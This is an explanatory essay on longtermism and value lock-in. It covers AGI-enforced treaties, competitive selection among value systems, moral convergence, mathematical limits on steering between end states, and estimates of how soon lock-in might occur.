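Ordinary treaties last only while the parties find them worth keeping. Suppose two equally strong countries could fight over some resource, and the war would destroy a fifth of it. Each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40%. But if one country will be strong enough in ten years to take everything, the other can't rely on its promise to respect an equal split, and so has a reason to attack now. Both would gain if the rising country could bind itself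 to keep that promise.

AGI might make that possible. In MacAskill's proposal, the two countries would write a treaty and give an AGI the goal of enforcing it, just as a single state could do with a constitution. They would also align all their military and police AI systems with the treaty, so that those systems would refuse a government's order to violate it. Each side would need to verify that the other had done this, which would require reading an AI system's goals from its internal workings far better than anyone can today. MacAskill thinks some such treaties would probably appeal to both sides because they would avoid the losses from conflict.

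Verification would be the hardest part. Inspectors might confirm that every system they examined was loyal to the treaty and still miss a hidden factory. A treaty also needs an interpreter when circumstances change, so it faces the same difficulties as keeping an AI judge faithful to what its makers meant. The better the enforcement, the more a drafting mistake matters. MacAskill notes that such treaties need not last for ever. An expiry date would be an easy precaution on Earth but a riskier one between galaxies, where renegotiating could take millions of years.

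### When competition decides

Without a world government, a binding agreement or a strong defence, competition could take the world somewhere that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an "evolutionary future". His main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were less well fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died out, moved away or took up farming. No one could have stopped this, because no one could coordinate across the whole Stone Age world.

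Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes where such a process might end. To compete, digital minds that can copy and redesign themselves might hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised modules, until an advanced economy ran with nobody conscious in it. Or they might stay conscious but give up play, art and friendship, because minds that only worked would multiply faster. Bostrom argued that if the fittest minds are not the ones worth caring about, only global coordination could change which kinds of mind prosper.

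Very small disadvantages are enough for this to happen. If one group's resources grow more slowly than its rivals' by s per year, the ratio of its share to theirs after t years is

(starting ratio) · e^(−st)

Suppose people who spend something on leisure and caring for the weak start with 99% of all resources, and this spending lowers their annual growth rate by 0.01 percentage points. They would hold half of all resources after 46,000 years and 1% after 92,000.

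The modern world doesn't look much like this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, for example, although Assadi thinks this costs them economically. He gives two reasons not to rely on such freedom. People today live far above subsistence, but population growth could eventually change that. Technology also changes too fast for the practices best suited to one era to take over before the next begins, but they would have time if invention slowed. Technological maturity could therefore leave a world of many competitors more exposed to selection, even though it could protect an existing ruler from upheaval.

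Assadi also offers a way to estimate the danger. If competition would inevitably decide the future without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defence, then the chance that it does so is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who gives each of them a 50% chance, assuming that the ones before it have failed, must accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. At 70% each, the minimum is 2.7%. The arithmetic is correct, but these minimums depend on the assumption that competition would inevitably decide the future if all three were missing. European states fought each other for centuries without a common government and now mostly cooperate, so loose and imperfect agreements may sometimes be enough.

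Selection and conquest can both end with one set of values everywhere, and Robin Hanson complains that people confuse them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he distinguishes a takeover, in which an immortal power imposes its values, from decentralised competition, in which the fittest values gradually become the most common. MacAskill would like institutions strong enough to limit competition between value systems while humanity reflects on which are best. Hanson replies that such institutions could become the power that fixes everyone's values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under competition. He gives no estimate of either speed, but the risk is real, because a regulator could make an irreversible mistake within decades, while slow selection leaves thousands of years to notice a problem.

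### Whether values can stop affecting success

A patient agent can respond to the threat from selection by behaving exactly as a ruthless competitor would, gathering just as many resources, and spending them on what it cares about once the competition is over. This idea is known as the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Roughly, the assumption is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy any strategy that works. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined it in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025.

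Values would then have no effect on competitive success, provided that:

- agents are willing to put off enjoying their resources for as long as the competition lasts;
- they can pass on their values to successors and copies at no extra cost;
- they are willing to use every tactic that their rivals use;
- they have nothing vulnerable to protect;
- nobody gains an advantage by destroying what others want to keep.

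Carlsmith doubts that all of this holds. Decent agents could be at a disadvantage because they might refuse to lie or exploit others, and might have fragile humans to look after. An agent that considers whether its strategy is cruel could also lose to one that doesn't. His extreme case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as it can. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner.

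Carlsmith argues that bargaining works against waste but not against locusts. Two groups squandering resources in a race to settle space would both prefer a slower race, so they have a reason to agree to one. A locust likes the waste, so it has no such reason. He concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over which kinds of agent may exist and expand, which frightens him because the same control could produce tyranny or stagnation.

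Armstrong and Sandberg's method of settlement makes burning galaxies look less useful. Their probes fly directly from home to almost every destination instead of hopping from one galaxy to the next, so there would be few hops to speed up. Extra energy at launch would still help. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy and gets it to a galaxy ten million light-years away 91,000 years sooner. But a galaxy is worth so much more than a launch that people who wanted it for almost any purpose would spend the extra energy too. They could also launch before they had finished reflecting, because the probes could, as MacAskill describes, build a radio telescope on arrival and wait for further instructions.

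One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated a chance of perhaps 80% that space combat mostly favours defenders, and inferred that ignoring locusts entirely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith says he often meets people who are confident about this, which surprises him. The 80% figure is a personal guess, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Selection between groups requires winners to expand at the losers' expense, and a strong defence prevents that once every galaxy has an owner.

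It would not prevent selection inside each territory. The weakest of the five conditions is the one about successors. An agent needs effort and caution to make sure that its copies, colonies and redesigned versions keep its aims, and agents that don't care what their descendants value can skip that work. Some countries founded colonies that later broke away, yet those colonies spread much of the founding country's language and law further than a more cautious country could have. An agent that copied itself carelessly might similarly leave more descendants, each a little different. Agents that didn't pass on their traits at all would leave nothing recognisable behind, so the most successful agents probably copy themselves faithfully but not perfectly. In that case, values keep varying and affecting success, so selection continues.

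This is a good reason to doubt that any value will survive unchanged in a competitive world, but early choices may still make a difference. The best strategy depends on what everyone else is doing, so there may be many stable outcomes instead of one optimum. Animals still have body plans that evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. Carlsmith adds that one strategy may beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first.

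It is also unclear how bad the locusts would be if they won. They would have to be highly intelligent to settle galaxies, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether such intelligence requires consciousness. He is more doubtful that competition would preserve pleasure, beauty or kindness to the weak.

### Whether reflection would lead everyone to the same place

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If so, people who start from different views might discover the same truths, as mathematicians in different countries prove the same theorems. Superintelligent advisers could speed this up by doing far more moral reasoning than humans ever have. They could also settle the factual disputes behind many moral ones, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia. Even a dictator might eventually see what is good and pursue it.

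Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this prediction in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think moral realism makes agreement about what is right more likely, but people would also have to act on what they agreed. The true morality might strike most of them as alien. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, those who suspect that the truth is demanding have a reason not to look for it. If moral beliefs don't automatically motivate people, they could accept the truth and ignore it, just as many people now think they ought to give more to charity but don't.

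Without moral realism, agreement becomes unlikely. Suppose that what is good, for each person, is whatever that person would value after ideal reflection. People would start from different intuitions and disagree about what ideal reflection is. Even two people who ended up wanting to maximise pleasure would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences have the most of it, and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people reflecting separately would reach the same answers to all these questions.

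They also think present agreement is a poor guide to future agreement. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth because they are useful for almost any purpose, but people who have plenty of both will turn to the things they want for their own sake, and may disagree about those. Social pressure also produces some agreement. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Most importantly, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same place will still be close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

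Liberal values may have spread over the past few centuries for reasons other than reflection leading people in one direction. Forethought's essay suggests three: liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars, liberal values may suit industrial economies, and countries benefit in trade from fitting in. None of these influences would be sure to continue once AI did all the work.

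Greater wealth may not help much either, although in theory people who have satisfied their own wants should spend more on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

They make a strong case against the hope that everyone will converge on the right values and act on them. But lasting influence depends on whether societies will converge at all, even on a mistake. If reflection, fashion or selection would lead every society to the same wrong view, nobody today could change that view by strengthening one society over another. The argument about endless open questions is some evidence against this broader kind of convergence. The argument about motivation is not, since people who all ignored morality might still end up living in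 much the same way.

### What trade between value systems could do

Disagreement would matter less if groups with different values could trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much well-being as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to the minority. By Armstrong and Sandberg's count of the galaxies that fusion probes could reach, the minority would give up little more than a billionth of them, and each side would get almost everything it wanted.

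Groups can also use the same resources to serve different values. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create beings that are both blissful and wise. This fails when each group always wants more of what it values and wants it in a specific form that the other doesn't. Two religions that value worship above everything but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who cares mostly about the environment.

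Threats could spoil much of this. A group that doesn't mind animal suffering could threaten to cause a great deal of it unless people who do mind hand over their resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that, on views that count bad things more heavily than good ones, threats that people carried out could cancel most of the future's value even if they used only a small fraction of its resources. The AI-enforced agreements that would make trade reliable could also make threats more credible, unless the first agreement banned threats.

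Trade also can only serve a set of values if someone who holds them has something to trade. If few people hold power when the bargaining starts, many values will go unrepresented. And if the majority can ban whatever it dislikes, a minority may be unable to trade for permission to do the one thing it cares about.

### How much room each outcome leaves for influence

Complete convergence would leave only one final set of values. People could still affect whether civilisation survives to reach it, how soon it does, and what happens on the way. They could also affect whether reflection happens before or after the powers divide up the galaxies, though the order would matter little if every owner eventually reached the same view. Selection that always produced the same winner would limit people's influence over the final values just as much, without requiring anyone to reflect.

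A lasting division leaves an enormous number of possible end states, because resources can be split in any proportions. It also gives a small group a different kind of influence. The group's effort has a tiny chance of changing the whole future if one power takes everything, but might have a fairly good chance of changing a tiny part of it under a lasting division. People who distrust bets on very small probabilities should find the second kind of influence easier to accept.

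The value of a tiny share of resources depends on what its holders want. People who could achieve their aims with one galaxy care almost entirely about getting a billionth of the resources rather than nothing, while people who always want more value each extra percentage point as much as the last. Trade makes a small share even more valuable compared with nothing, since it is enough to bargain with.

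### What would count as evidence

Lasting division would look more likely if intercepting a projectile stayed much cheaper than launching one as ranges grew, if several countries kept independent access to space, and if rival governments learned to inspect each other's military AI. It would look less likely if anyone gained a monopoly on space launch or discovered a weapon that was effective at any distance.

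The main sign of continuing selection would be that restraint puts actors at a disadvantage in the long run. Companies and armies that drop their safeguards may well gain an advantage for a few years, but perhaps only because the others haven't adapted yet. Stronger evidence would be careless groups of AI agents still outgrowing careful ones after the careful ones had copied every technique they were willing to use.

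Convergence is the easiest of the three to test early. Researchers could have people or AI systems with very different moral views reflect separately, using different methods, and then compare their answers to questions on which agreement brings no practical benefit. AI systems trained on the same texts would be poor subjects because their views would be too similar from the start. Researchers would also have to check whether participants acted on their conclusions when doing so required a sacrifice. If participants' views moved further apart the longer they reflected, that would be evidence that starting points matter.

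## How precisely anyone can steer between end states

Even if the world could settle into several end states, people can shape the far future only if they can tell which actions lead towards the better ones. Their influence depends on how close the world is to a boundary between basins of attraction, and on how often they are right about which way to push.

### Leverage near a boundary

Suppose a single number gives the world's position relative to such a boundary. Above zero the world ends up in the better state, and below zero in the worse one. Nobody knows the number exactly, so the best available estimate is a bell curve with its centre at m and a standard deviation of σ. A push of size δ towards the better side changes the outcome only if the world would otherwise have been on the wrong side by less than δ. When δ is much smaller than σ, the probability of that is about

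(δ / σ) · φ(m / σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The curve is about 0.4 high at its peak, so the push raises the chance of the better state by at most 0.4 · δ/σ.

If the uncertainty is a thousand times the size of the push, the gain is at most 0.04 percentage points, and only when the best estimate puts the world right on the boundary. The gain is about seven times smaller when the estimate is two standard deviations from the boundary, and about 3,000 times smaller when it is four.

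The spread σ covers both ignorance about the present and future accidents. Measuring the present more accurately removes some of the ignorance, but it doesn't make a given push more effective on average. The measurement may show that the world is near the boundary, where the push has more effect, or far from it, where the push has less, and these possibilities balance exactly. Better measurement still helps people who can choose whether to push, because they can save their effort for cases near the boundary.

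The formula also assumes that the push goes in the right direction. If people choose the right direction with probability q, and a push in the wrong direction does as much harm as one in the right direction does good, the expected gain is multiplied by (2q − 1). It falls to half if q is 75% and to a tenth if q is 55%. In the example, a q of 55% reduces the gain from 0.04 percentage points to 0.004, or 1 in 25,000. If a push in the wrong direction does 22% more harm than one in the right direction does good, the expected gain at 55% is zero.

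For political questions, 55% may be fair. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance by five years out, although Tarsney points out that it stayed significantly above chance. Thorstad knows of no studies that test forecasts over centuries outside a few narrow scientific fields.

### When basins interlock

Basins can interlock like the colours in a marbled cake, so even a carefully measured starting point may not be enough to predict where the system will end up. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) called this problem final-state sensitivity, showed that it is common in systems with several attractors, and defined a number that measures how severe it is.

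To estimate the number, researchers run a model from many random starting points, run it again with each point shifted by a small distance ε, and count how often the final state changes. The share of points that change falls in proportion to

ε^α

The exponent α is the dimension of the space of possible states minus the dimension of the boundary. A flat map has two dimensions and a smooth boundary on it has one, so α is 1, and halving the measurement error halves the share of unpredictable points. If the boundary is so crinkled that its dimension is 1.9, α is only 0.1, and halving the share requires reducing the measurement error by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

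Ordinary chaos makes a system's path hard to predict, but not necessarily its end state, as Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues (2016) explain in *Basin entropy*. We can't forecast a leaf's path down a turbulent river, but we can still predict where it will finish if the river runs into a single lake. Conversely, regular parts can combine into a system with an unpredictable end state. In *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons*, Lamb and Le (2025) connected two simple model neurons that each fire regularly on their own. The pair settles into either a regular pattern or a chaotic one, and the boundary between the two basins is fractal, with more detail at every level of magnification. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) reports an even lower exponent for the Hénon map, a standard two-variable model whose state either stays on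 an attractor or flies off to infinity.

| System | α | Extra precision needed to halve the unpredictable share | To cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any smooth boundary | 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| Two connected neurons | 0.18 | 50 times | 400,000 times |
| Boundary of dimension 1.9 on a map | 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| Hénon map | 0.07 | 21,000 times | 240 trillion times |

Interlocking basins make steering harder, as well as forecasting. Where the basins form thin alternating strips, a push that carries the world across many of them is about as likely to leave it in a worse strip as in a better one, and a stronger push doesn't improve the odds.

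The exponent can make a system look less predictable than it is. In the neuron model, the chaotic basin takes up the vast majority of the space, so someone who always predicted chaos would usually be right. The exponent can also make a system look more predictable than it is. Daza and colleagues describe a particle that moves between two hollows until friction stops it. The boundary is smooth whatever the friction, but when friction is low it winds through so much of the space that it is hard to predict which hollow the particle will stop in.

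McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) expected fractal boundaries to be common in typical dynamical systems. Nobody knows whether societies have them. Estimating α takes thousands of runs from slightly different starting points, but we have only one run of history and no agreed equations for simulating others. Tarsney considers whether societies are this sensitive in the respects that matter for the long run, but leaves the question open. Tetlock attributes the failure of long-range political forecasts to the butterfly effect. But those forecasts concern the path that societies take, so their failure is weak evidence about end states.

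Societies also differ from these models in ways that could make steering easier or harder. People try to avoid disasters they see coming, which might give survival a broad and simple basin. But accidents keep disturbing societies, much as random noise disturbs a physical system. *Final state sensitivity in noisy chaotic scattering* (2021) treats such noise as a second source of uncertainty alongside measurement error. In one setting the exponent for noise is 0.109, so the noise would have to become nearly 600 times weaker to halve the share of starting points whose outcome is uncertain. Noise may still help anyone trying to steer, because it blurs the finest strips together. The probability of each outcome then changes more smoothly from one starting point to the next, so a push might shift the odds slightly in a direction people could learn to predict.

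### Lacking control and lacking knowledge

Tarsney separates two reasons for doubting that anyone can steer the far future. According to the control challenge, nothing we could do would improve it much, even if we knew the exact chance of every outcome of every action. According to the epistemic challenge, some actions might improve it a lot, but we can't tell them apart from actions that do nothing or make things worse.

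Tarsney finds the second challenge much more plausible. He imagines a person with ordinary abilities who knows all the chances and so could write a book of precise instructions for the world's key people and institutions. The book could include enough new theorems, scientific discoveries and surprising predictions to persuade them to follow it. It is hard to believe that no such book would do lasting good. So if we can't improve the far future, it is because we don't know which instructions to write.

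This argument is convincing unless selection or moral convergence would produce the same values whatever anyone did. In that case, no book could change those values, though one might still prevent extinction. Whoever wrote the book would also have to know far more than any research programme could discover, so the argument gives little reason to expect that a realistic improvement in our knowledge would be enough to steer between end states.

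Thorstad suggests that somewhere in the world there may be seventeen children whose lives would greatly improve the course of history if each received treatment against blindness on exactly the right day. A donor with $5,000 might be able to pay for the treatments, but she has no way of finding the children, so in practice she chooses among half a dozen charities. Thorstad calls this problem option unawareness. At least one of the billions of possible actions probably has long-run benefits that outweigh all short-run effects, but the handful a person has thought of probably includes no such action. Research can add options to that handful, but it helps most when a few hours of reading would be enough to find them.

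People often don't know what makes an institutional change last. Tarsney points out that a good constitutional arrangement may need to be strong enough to withstand a period of bad leadership and flexible enough to adapt when circumstances change. Many reforms might last for a very long time with the right safeguards, but nobody knows what those are. Finding out could be very valuable if he is right that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, but would have almost no value if the main obstacle is lack of control.

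### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to organise estimates of what a change is worth. They multiply three quantities:

- significance, the average value that the new state of affairs adds per unit of time;
- persistence, how long it lasts;
- contingency, the share of that time for which it would not have existed anyway.

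A proposal from *How to Make the Future Better* can serve as a test case. New space laws and treaties could include a clause that makes any claim to resources outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. Suppose that a campaign gets the clause adopted and that governments then have a 0.5% chance of dropping it each year. Without the campaign, they would have had a 2% chance each year of adopting it anyway. (All the numbers here are invented.) The clause lasts 200 years on average, which is its persistence. But the campaign stops making a difference as soon as either event happens, which takes 1 / (0.005 + 0.02) = 40 years on average. Contingency is therefore 40/200, or 20%. If the clause adds v of value per year, getting it adopted is worth

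v · 200 · 20% = 40v

This is another form of the two-state formula used in models like Tarsney's, and it shows why the factors can't be estimated separately. If better drafting makes the clause ten times less likely to be dropped, persistence rises to 2,000 years but contingency falls to 2.4%, so the total rises only to about 49v. An analyst who left contingency at 20% would get 400v.

Significance can also change during an institution's life. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, mentions MacAskill's example of ScotsCare, a charity for Scots in London founded when they were poor and faced discrimination. That situation has ended, and the founders would presumably want the charity to do something else now.

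A harder problem is deciding which feature to evaluate. A clause against claiming other stars does almost nothing while nobody can reach them. It matters because it might be in force when the first probes leave, and so affect who owns the galaxies for billions of years. In that case the feature to evaluate is the allocation of galaxies, and the estimate depends on how likely the campaign is to change it. Suppose that:

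- the campaign has a 10% chance of success;
- the first probes leave 30 years later, when there is a 47% chance that a successful campaign still makes the difference between having the clause and not having it;
- there is a 1% chance that the clause restrains people who would otherwise have taken what they wanted;
- an agreed allocation is 60% likely to be better than a grab, and equally bad if it is worse, which leaves a fifth of the effect.

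The product is about 1 in 10,000. That could be enormously valuable if galaxies are at stake, but it falls to zero if the 60% should be 50%, and no historical record would show which figure is right. MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as a useful heuristic that won't suit every case, and it at least makes these guesses explicit.

### How wide the target is

Some aims are easier to steer towards because more of the possible futures count as success. Avoiding extinction is the broadest aim, since almost any future with people in it qualifies, and it is often the one where the right direction is clearest. Thorstad accepts the case for searching for asteroids partly because astronomers have a good record of predicting the distant future and good models of the damage from impacts. The only remaining question of value is whether human survival would be good.

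Avoiding an AI takeover is almost as broad a goal, but it is harder to know which actions help. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. They get this figure by guessing that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next century, and that the money would remove at least 1% of that risk. Experts tend to put the chance at 1–10%.

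A low estimate of the initial risk is conservative about the spending's possible benefit, but it makes the possible harm more important. On these numbers, 99.9% of worlds would have avoided catastrophe without the spending. If the spending caused a catastrophe in just 1 in 100,000 of those worlds, it would do as much harm as good. If the initial risk were 10% instead, the spending would prevent a catastrophe in 1 world in 1,000, and would have to cause one about a hundred times as often to cancel its benefit.

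Efforts to steer the future could realistically backfire. Thorstad notes that effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry safer. They may have helped fund a company that will build dangerous systems. Longtermists also lobbied for limits on computer chip exports to China, which may have worsened relations between the world's two most powerful countries.

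These doubts matter more if the future is short. With 10¹⁴ future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $100 of AI safety work saves 100 lives in expectation. If the donor is only 55% confident that the work will help rather than harm, and mistakes do as much harm as successes do good, that falls to 10 lives, still 400 times the figure for bednets. But if a constant yearly extinction risk of 0.1% leaves only 10¹¹ future lives, the benefit falls from 0.1 lives to 0.01 at the same level of confidence, which is less than half the figure for bednets. The donor would then need to be at least 62.5% confident for AI safety work to match bednets.

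Preventing a permanent dictatorship is a similar target, because it rules out some terrible outcomes without requiring a choice among the rest. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and having armies buy AI from more than one supplier. Nearly everyone who does not expect to hold that power can support these measures. Other measures reduce one risk of dictatorship but increase another. For example, strengthening a democracy so that it stays ahead of a foreign autocracy also increases the reward for seizing power inside the democracy.

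Helping one country to win is a narrower aim and much harder to get right. The United States and China already devote immense resources to competing with each other, so one more donor or official adds very little. Supporting the more democratic country may not secure a democratic future, because a government that no longer needs human workers or soldiers has less reason to remain democratic.

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, have similar doubts about trying to improve values and institutions in general. Talented people have been trying to do this for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. Improvements in culture or government also lack the clear mechanism that makes extinction last. The probabilities are "squishy", meaning that reasonable people can disagree widely about them. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that such evidence should perhaps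 change our estimates only a little, like the noisy forecasts in the model that Thorstad borrows. Arguments that AI could preserve institutions for millions of years offer a possible mechanism, but they don't help us know which institutions to support.

A near-best future may be the narrowest target. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill in Forethought's *Better Futures* collection, defines this as a future with at least 90% of the value humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace, with nature restored. This utopia could still miss most of the achievable value if it were far too small, or if its people treated digital minds badly or were wrong about what makes a life go well.

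One reason is that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, so that a serious failure in any one of them would remove most of the value. Suppose there are five factors, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100%. If value is their average, the future has a 50% chance of reaching at least half the maximum value. If value is their product, the chance is about 1 in 1,300.

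Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. By their definition, if common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, a 50-50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who thinks that gamble is clearly worse has reason to think the target is wider than they claim.

MacAskill argues that because the target is narrow, people should work on the quality of the future as well as on survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that its expected future if it survives is 10% as good as the best one. Removing all the risk would add 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future perfect would add 72%, or 36 times as much. But nobody can completely solve either problem. If the same effort solves only 1/36 as much of the second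 problem as of the first, the advantage disappears, and this could easily happen when people disagree about what a perfect future would be. MacAskill regards doubts about tractability as the strongest argument against his view.

Greaves and Tarsney conclude that the usual argument for longtermism supports only a "minimal" version, in which philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should do much more about existential risks from technology. This version is compatible with ending the increase once such work receives 2% of the world's income. An "expansive" version would apply to nearly every decision and would still hold if the work received more than half of the world's income. Greaves and Tarsney find the case for it much more speculative, because many decisions, such as how to plan a city's buses or what to eat for breakfast, don't include an option to work on existential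 risk. They allow a few additions to the minimal version, such as investing money for future philanthropists or helping humanity to settle space.

Thorstad's list is shorter because he doubts that work on engineered pandemics and AI clearly qualifies. There is less evidence about those risks than about asteroids, and they are harder to forecast. He also sees a dilemma, since high existential risk reduces the value of preventing any one catastrophe, as in his constant-risk model, but low risk makes it hard to find one to prevent. The dilemma disappears if the time of perils hypothesis is true.

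### Keeping options open

People who don't know which future is best could try to reach a position from which their successors can still find it. MacAskill calls such a position viatopia. In the introduction to Forethought's collection, he says it would probably be a society with very little existential risk, many flourishing moral views and careful collective decisions. One version is the long reflection, a period of perhaps many centuries in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars.

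Reflecting before choosing an end state could bring a large gain. If the better of two end states has a value of +1 and the worse −1, people who choose today with 55% confidence can expect 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. If three centuries of successful reflection would raise their confidence to 90%, they could then expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If failed reflection leaves the world in either state with equal probability, waiting is better as long as the risk of failure is below 50% per century. If failure always leads to the worse state, the risk has to stay below about 15% per century.

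These limits depend on reflection working. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, and he expects it to change them little in future. If three centuries of debate raised confidence only from 55% to 60%, the expected value would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and a 9% risk per century of ending in the worse state would more than cancel that gain.

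A long reflection would also need protection, because an ideology whose followers built the strongest army could win before the reflection was finished. MacAskill accepts that this leads to a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He suggests protecting certain forms of free speech and adopting international rules that stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

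This brings back Hanson's worry that whoever enforces such rules could end up fixing everyone's values. MacAskill's critics and supporters can agree to count that danger as part of the risk of failure, but they disagree about its size. No government has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no record from which to estimate how often one would abuse that power, or to judge whether a limit of 15% per century is generous.

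Attempts to slow down AI development raise the same problem. *How to Make the Future Better* considers letting one country or coalition build a large lead in AI, so that it can slow down at the most dangerous stage. MacAskill warns that this could produce a single, extremely powerful group and so make autocracy more likely. He prefers versions that divide power among several companies, a coalition of democracies or a global project.

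The Crooked Timber post argues for institutions that prevent empires and sustain a variety of cultures. Its example is the great philosophical diversity of ancient China's Hundred Schools of Thought during the Warring States period. The post suggests that diversity benefits from the absence of an empire but doesn't require permanent war. It also objects that longtermists have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. This objection applies less to keeping options open than to imposing particular values, but someone still has to decide which options to protect and who may close them.

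Expiry dates can limit that authority. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should need fresh approval after a fixed period, or after a fixed amount of computation if AI greatly speeds up social change. He cites Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for a permanent arrangement started after five years, and it took effect four years later.

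Intelsat's members could still leave. An expiry date would offer less protection against a body that controlled every army, because nobody could force it to step down. The clause on claims outside the solar system avoids this danger because existing governments could adopt it without creating a new authority. But then no one would be responsible for stopping whoever launches first.

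## How likely lock-in is, and how soon

Keeping options open is worthwhile only if something would otherwise close them. Even if AGI makes it feasible to preserve a set of values for millions of years, people may never do so, or may do so too late for anyone alive today to influence the result.

### The waiting argument

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If the world has a fixed chance h of entering a stable state each year, the chance that it enters one within t years is

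1 − (1 − h)^t

This approaches 100% as t grows, however small h is. If h is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 63% after 10,000 years and 99.995% after 100,000.

The argument fails if h falls towards zero fast enough. If the chance of entry is 1% this century and halves every century after that, the world has only about a 2% chance of ever settling. If the chance instead falls more slowly, to half of 1% in the second century, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the world is certain to settle eventually but has only a 15% chance of doing so within a billion years.

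Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that if stable states ever became permanently very unlikely, that would suggest some stabilisation had already happened. This is convincing if they became unlikely because people deliberately prevented lock-in, since a ban on permanent rule has to be permanent to work. The chance could also shrink because settlers scatter through space and can no longer coordinate, but Finnveden and his colleagues count that as lock-in too. Lock-in then covers so many outcomes that we can infer little from its near certainty about whether anyone's values will last.

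Exits also have to be much rarer than entries. If the world leaves stable states at a rate of e per year, it spends a share h / (h + e) of the long run in them. With h at 1 in 10,000, that share is 99% if e is 1 in a million, but only 9% if e is 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, gives a reason to expect exits to be much rarer. Societies that oppose lock-in keep getting new chances to change their minds, while a few years under a society that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent. But this assumes that attempts at lock-in succeed. If most of them collapsed within a few centuries, as past attempts did, the asymmetry would disappear. The waiting argument therefore relies on the argument that lasting institutions are feasible, and doesn't independently support that claim.

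Extinction is also a stable state, and it might come before value lock-in. If extinction is ten times as likely as lock-in each year, the chance that it comes first is ten in eleven.

Even if its assumptions hold, the argument doesn't show when the world would enter an absorbing state. Entry is practically certain within a billion years whether the yearly chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, but the chance of entry within the next century is 63% at the higher rate and 0.01% at the lower. So one can consistently expect lock-in at some point and doubt that it will come soon. One reason for doubt is that no central authority has ever had much control over how culture develops, and AI might not change that quickly.

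Calendar time could be a poor guide to how soon lock-in might happen, though. Karnofsky points out that digital people might live much faster than we do. A society running a thousand times faster would go through 100,000 years of politics in a century. Even if the chance of lock-in were only 1 in 10,000 in each of those years, lock-in would be almost certain within the century.

### MacAskill's estimate for this century

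In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

Variance measures how widely possible values spread around their average. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. A one in three chance that this century settles the outcome completely, and otherwise changes nothing, would reduce the expected variance by a third. So would a century that is certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other. Because nothing becomes final in the second case, MacAskill's figure is not a probability of lock-in. It is also a personal judgement, and a fall in variance does not show that anyone can influence which outcome occurs.

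His reasoning has four steps. The first is that AGI will probably arrive this century. When he wrote in August 2025, forecasters on the platform Metaculus put the chance at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

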